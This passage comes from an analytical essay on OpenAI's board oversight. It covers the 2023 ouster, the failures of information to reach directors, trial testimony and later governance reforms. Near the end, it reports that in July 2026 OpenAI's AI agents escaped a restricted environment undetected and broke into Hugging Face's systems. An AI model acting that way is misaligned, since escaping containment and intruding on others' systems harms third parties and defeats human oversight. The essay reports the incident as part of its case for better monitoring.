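If the main problem was that directors asked for too little, they should have got good answers when they did ask, and they should have kept meeting the same kind of surprise because they had made no rule to prevent it. Toner asked for the safety panel's papers and got them, which fits this explanation. So does the lack of any published account of a standing order, after ChatGPT or the Indian test, that management report every release and every skipped review. The Startup Fund is evidence against it, since the directors asked about the fund and reportedly waited months for an answer. With one quick answer and one slow one, it is hard to say how Altman would have responded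 to a more demanding board.

The remaining explanation is that the board had legal power without practical leverage. Such a board could learn the facts and reach a decision but could not make it last, and Altman was back within five days. Money was part of the reason. According to later press reports, the investment firm Thrive Capital was close to a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees cash out shares worth millions. Thrive paused the deal within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Many employees therefore had a financial reason to want him back, and the board's control of every vote did not change that.

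The directors' legal power still gave them some leverage. Employees could leave but could not remove a director, so Altman's side had to negotiate for the resignations. The departing directors obtained an outside investigation, and Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats. But the board's weak leverage over employees does not explain why a director learned about the fund at a dinner party.

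Witnesses at the trial suggested bad legal advice as another cause. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that outside experts thought poor governance was more likely. They are probably right, but "poor governance" could describe any of the four explanations.

### The right to inspect company records

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine a corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If management refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the corporation must prove that the purpose is improper. Delaware judges have called the right "essentially unfettered". Each director holds this right individually, so Toner or McCauley could have used it without a board vote.

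OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state applies most of its corporate code to nonprofits, including directors' right to inspect corporate records under Section 220. But the nonprofit's own files probably held little beyond minutes, tax papers and grant records. The test results, release plans and commercial contracts belonged to its subsidiaries. Section 220 lets shareholders see a subsidiary's records, within limits, if their corporation could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary. The sentence about directors mentions only the corporation's own records. A judge might well have read it to cover subsidiaries' records too, because the nonprofit controlled the whole business, but the directors could not have been sure.

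The nonprofit controlled the company's general partner, so a majority of the board could have ordered the company to hand over any information it wanted. The outside directors had that majority on their own until 31 May 2023. After that, they needed an insider's vote or a court's help.

Neither route covered the Startup Fund. Altman owned the fund's general partner, so the fund was not the nonprofit's subsidiary, and the directors had no clear right to see its partnership agreement unless OpenAI kept a copy. OpenAI's lawyers very likely kept one, but a director would have had to know the agreement mattered before asking for it.

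A right to documents is of limited use when directors don't know what to ask for. A director can ask for the panel's decisions on three named features, as Toner more or less did, but can't usefully ask for everything that might turn out to be important. ChatGPT is the clearest example, because OpenAI's executives decided to release it only about two weeks beforehand. If a director had asked for every release plan on 1 November 2022, a complete and honest answer would not have included ChatGPT.

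A standing duty to report works better, because managers must then come forward without being asked. Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up such reporting for the risks that matter most to their company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report food safety problems to the board.

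OpenAI's directors did more than that. They discussed the safety of GPT-4's features at a meeting, and at least one of them checked the papers. A court would be very unlikely to find bad faith, which is the legal test. But the board had no known safety committee or reporting rule either, and avoiding bad faith is a low standard for a board whose whole purpose was the safe development of AI.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

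Directors both advise and supervise the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, presents an economic model of the tension between these jobs. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to monitor and overrule him. More independent directors are more likely to interfere, which gives him more reason to withhold information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management, because the chief executive will tell it more.

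A much simpler version of the idea fits on one line. Let *V* be the value of the board's advice to the chief executive, *p* the chance that telling the directors leads them to intervene, and *C* what an intervention would cost him. If silence carries no risk, disclosure pays only when

*V* > *p* × *C*.

Suppose the advice is worth 10 to him and he would lose 100 from an intervention. He gains by disclosing if the chance of intervention is below 10%. At 5%, his expected loss is 5, which is less than the advice is worth. At 20%, his expected loss is 20, and he does better to say nothing.

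Now suppose the directors have a 30% chance of finding out even if he says nothing, and his silence would then lose him trust worth 50. Keeping quiet has an expected loss of 15. Speaking up, at the 20% risk of intervention, loses him 20 but brings advice worth 10, for a net loss of 10, so disclosure is now the better choice. A board can therefore get more information by making silence easier to detect, without becoming friendlier.

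OpenAI's board got worse on both counts in 2023. Hoffman's departure lowered *V* by taking away a good deal of the business advice Altman might have wanted. The chance of discovery probably fell too, because fewer outside directors were talking to fewer people. The effect of the board's weak leverage is harder to determine. If Altman thought the directors could never successfully overrule him, he had less to fear both from telling them things and from being caught withholding them.

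The model fits the Startup Fund quite well. Altman needed no advice about who should own it, and raising the subject could only invite interference. The model fits the ChatGPT launch badly. Sutskever testified that a majority of the board had been friendly with Altman then, and under the model a friendly board should have been told more. The company also expected a small release that few directors would have tried to stop, so indifference explains the silence better than calculation does. The simple version of the model also leaves out false statements, which were the complaint in the cases of GPT-4's reviews and Toner's seat.

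A friendly board doesn't make much sense for OpenAI either. Adams and Ferreira were thinking of shareholders, who benefit from good advice because it raises profits. OpenAI's founders wanted directors who might slow the company down. Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the jobs of advising and monitoring, as German companies do with their management and supervisory boards.

### McCauley's and Schizer's testimony

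McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. The board's job was to oversee the for-profit company beneath it, and its primary way of doing so "was being called into question", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In this account, the directors had real authority, but it depended on Altman's honesty.

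*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* also reports McCauley saying that Altman's dishonesty caused "crisis events" every few months. If so, the directors had several chances to set up another source of information before the autumn of 2023. The same article has her describing the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as being about a launch in India, which seems to merge two separate incidents. The mistake could be McCauley's or the reporter's, so her testimony is more reliable on how the board worked than on the details of particular events.

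David Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert hired by Musk's lawyers, also testified. He had spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees but had never testified as an expert before. According to the Mendocino Voice, he said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

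Nearly all his answers were hypothetical, so their value depends on whether the facts Musk's lawyers asked him to assume were accurate. He could tell the jury that a chief executive should not mislead a board, but he had no first-hand knowledge of whether Altman had done so.

Schizer aimed one of his criticisms at the directors as much as at Altman. He thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft agreement without properly assessing what it received in return. If he was right, the board had neglected a question it knew about, because directors can see that a $10 billion investment calls for an independent valuation even if the chief executive is not candid with them.

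OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson attacked Schizer's expertise, pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board has to do. Lopatto, who was reporting on the trial, found this part of the cross-examination weak, and the gaps in Schizer's expertise were irrelevant to oversight. Jackson's questioning about money was stronger. He said the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had even more if the board had done its job.

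Local News Matters reported that OpenAI then called three experts of its own. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, had studied the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit did. John Coates of Harvard Law School said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had offered opinions on the Microsoft deals without any numbers to support them. Louis Dudney, an accountant, traced how OpenAI had spent Musk's donations.

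Coates's criticism seriously weakens Schizer's view of the Microsoft agreement, and Hemel's comparison shows that it is not unusual for a charity to control a large business. But none of the three is reported to have defended leaving directors uninformed. Hemel's evidence arguably makes the board's difficulties more puzzling, since it formally had more control than most boards.

### What would have prevented each failure

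Five fairly ordinary changes might have helped the old board. OpenAI could have filled the empty seats, paid every outside director to spend more time on the role, or hired staff who worked only for the board. It could also have required notice of every launch and given safety staff a direct line to the directors. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each change would have prevented a failure or caught it sooner.

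| Failure | Filled seats | Paid directors | Board staff | Notice of launches | Direct line from safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about ChatGPT | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Wrong assurance about GPT-4 reviews | No | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Silence about the test in India | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably |
| Late discovery of who owned the Startup Fund | No | Perhaps | Probably | No | No |
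| False reason for skipping GPT-4 Turbo's review | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Misreported views about Toner's seat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unchecked complaints in autumn 2023 | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably | No | Perhaps |
| Reversal of the dismissal | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No | No |

Filling the vacant seats would have done little to keep the board better informed, because most of the information failures began while the seats were full. It might have changed the outcome, though, because a board with more outside directors would not have depended on Sutskever, and someone might have insisted on interviews or warned how employees would react.

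OpenAI had already partly tested the effect of paying directors, since Zilis and Hurd were receiving fees when the company released ChatGPT without consulting the board. Fees can buy more of directors' time, but directors have to spend that time on something other than reading management's slides, such as the phone calls they could have made in autumn 2023.

A lawyer or analyst who answered only to the outside directors would probably have been the most useful addition. They could have compared each of Altman's assurances with the panel's records, searched federal filings for the fund, and checked his investments against a list of OpenAI's suppliers. In the autumn, they could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo. A good one would have cost more than the roughly $225,000 that the nonprofit spent on everything except grants in 2023, but the company could easily have afforded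 it. Because the company would then have been paying for its own supervision, as companies generally do with their auditors, the directors would have needed the power to hire and fire this person.

A rule that management must tell the board about launches in advance would have worked for ChatGPT only if it covered every public release. Companies often promise to tell the board about "major" or "significant" releases, but that wording would have missed ChatGPT, because OpenAI's staff thought of it as a low-key research preview. The rule would also have had to cover tests by Microsoft. If management had also been required to attach the safety panel's decision, the notice would have corrected the mistake about GPT-4's features.

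With a direct line from safety staff, the board would not have needed McCauley's chance conversation to learn about India. Directors would also have heard about problems early, while they were still small enough for a short discussion. Murati wrote down her complaints about Altman's management in September 2022, but the directors seem to have taken them up only a year later, when they were already thinking of dismissing him.

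None of the changes in the table would have stopped Altman from misreporting one director's views to another, which the directors caught by talking to each other. The changes also would not reliably have kept him out of office, although a better-documented case for removing him might have persuaded some employees to wait.

### What OpenAI repaired

The new board's first changes were to its membership. In November 2023 Altman and Taylor told employees that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. This addressed the complaint that Microsoft, the largest investor, had heard about Altman's dismissal only a minute before everyone else. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024. Taylor also promised directors with experience ranging from technology to safety and policy.

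OpenAI named three more outside directors in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. They knew far more about large organisations than Toner or McCauley did, but none was known for work on AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court that this worried her. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, joined the board that August and brought some of the missing expertise.

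OpenAI announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines, more board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline at the same time. These measures closely match the problems with the Startup Fund and the Indian test. By creating the hotline, the new board in effect accepted that employees had needed a safer way to raise concerns, even as it expressed full confidence in Altman. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would read the reports, and the hotline would be much less useful to directors if reports went to the company's legal department instead of to them.

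The largest change was the Safety and Security Committee, the kind of board committee that Fan and Nguyen want the law to require. Altman sat on it at first but left in September 2024, when the board gave it stronger powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI made those powers part of a binding agreement. The committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

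This also gives the board more leverage. Dismissing Altman put every employee's job and shares in doubt. A two-week delay to one product doesn't, so a committee is more likely to order it and the staff are more likely to accept it. The old board could in theory have ordered a delay too, but it had no committee that considered delays as part of its regular work.

California's agreement also requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, this gives the board almost all the help the old board lacked, although the people who provide it still work for the company.

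The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair also receives everything that management regularly gives the company's directors, and anything else it gives them about safety. This sensibly separates monitoring from advice, but it entitles the chair only to information that management gives the directors. The same rule would not have informed the chair about ChatGPT in November 2022, because management apparently gave the directors nothing about it. The committee's power to approve safety decisions is a better protection, because management has to bring those decisions to it.

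The agreement also replaced the old test of independence. Most of the company's directors must now be people who do not work there and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. Because Altman works there, he cannot count as independent, regardless of his equity. However, the company's board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain objected in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that some directors OpenAI called independent had ties to it through other businesses.

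State attorneys general also now represent humanity's interests in OpenAI more actively. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general can now meet members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year and senior company executives every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to changes such as giving up its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

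### How the repairs stood in 2026

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the nonprofit and the company shared all but one of their directors. The shared directors have one duty to the mission and another to a business with shareholders. The agreement requires them to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, and to have yearly training on their two roles, but they still have to notice when a commercial decision has become a safety decision.

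OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards in July. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their arrival to a possible stock market debut in 2027. Both men run large companies, so OpenAI is again relying on directors who must find time for it alongside very demanding jobs.

Paul Christiano joined on 9 September as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. He had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, and later advised the US government on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He was keeping his government post but would stay out of its work on OpenAI and its model evaluations.

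Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before California's deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. The complaint about overlap is fair, but it undervalues the choice of director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. Sutskever was the only member of the old board with comparable technical knowledge of AI safety, and he worked for Altman.

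Conflicts of interest remain harder to fix. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all reportedly held shares. It also notes that Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. The Startup Fund was difficult because the directors did not know about Altman's position in it. These interests are public, so the question is whether enough directors are free of them to make the decisions.

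OpenAI's legal structure also gives investors a power they lacked in 2023. Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, although Not For Private Gain notes that the other shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit still appoints the replacements. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the nonprofit could sell its whole financial stake and keep this control, which comes from a separate class of shares. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that opposes OpenAI's arrangements. They report that California has confirmed that it is investigating the company.

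The safety committee's resources are less clear than its powers. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the committee would need to be well resourced to be effective, and that a non-public document from 2024 set out much of its authority. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the agents had escaped a restricted environment without anyone at OpenAI noticing. Even a candid chief executive cannot tell the board about something the company has not detected, so directors also depend on the quality of the company's monitoring.

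Outside experts may help directors rely less on Altman for information. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The procedures include talking to employees, disclosing the assessors' own conflicts and publishing their findings, which directors will be able to read without asking Altman.
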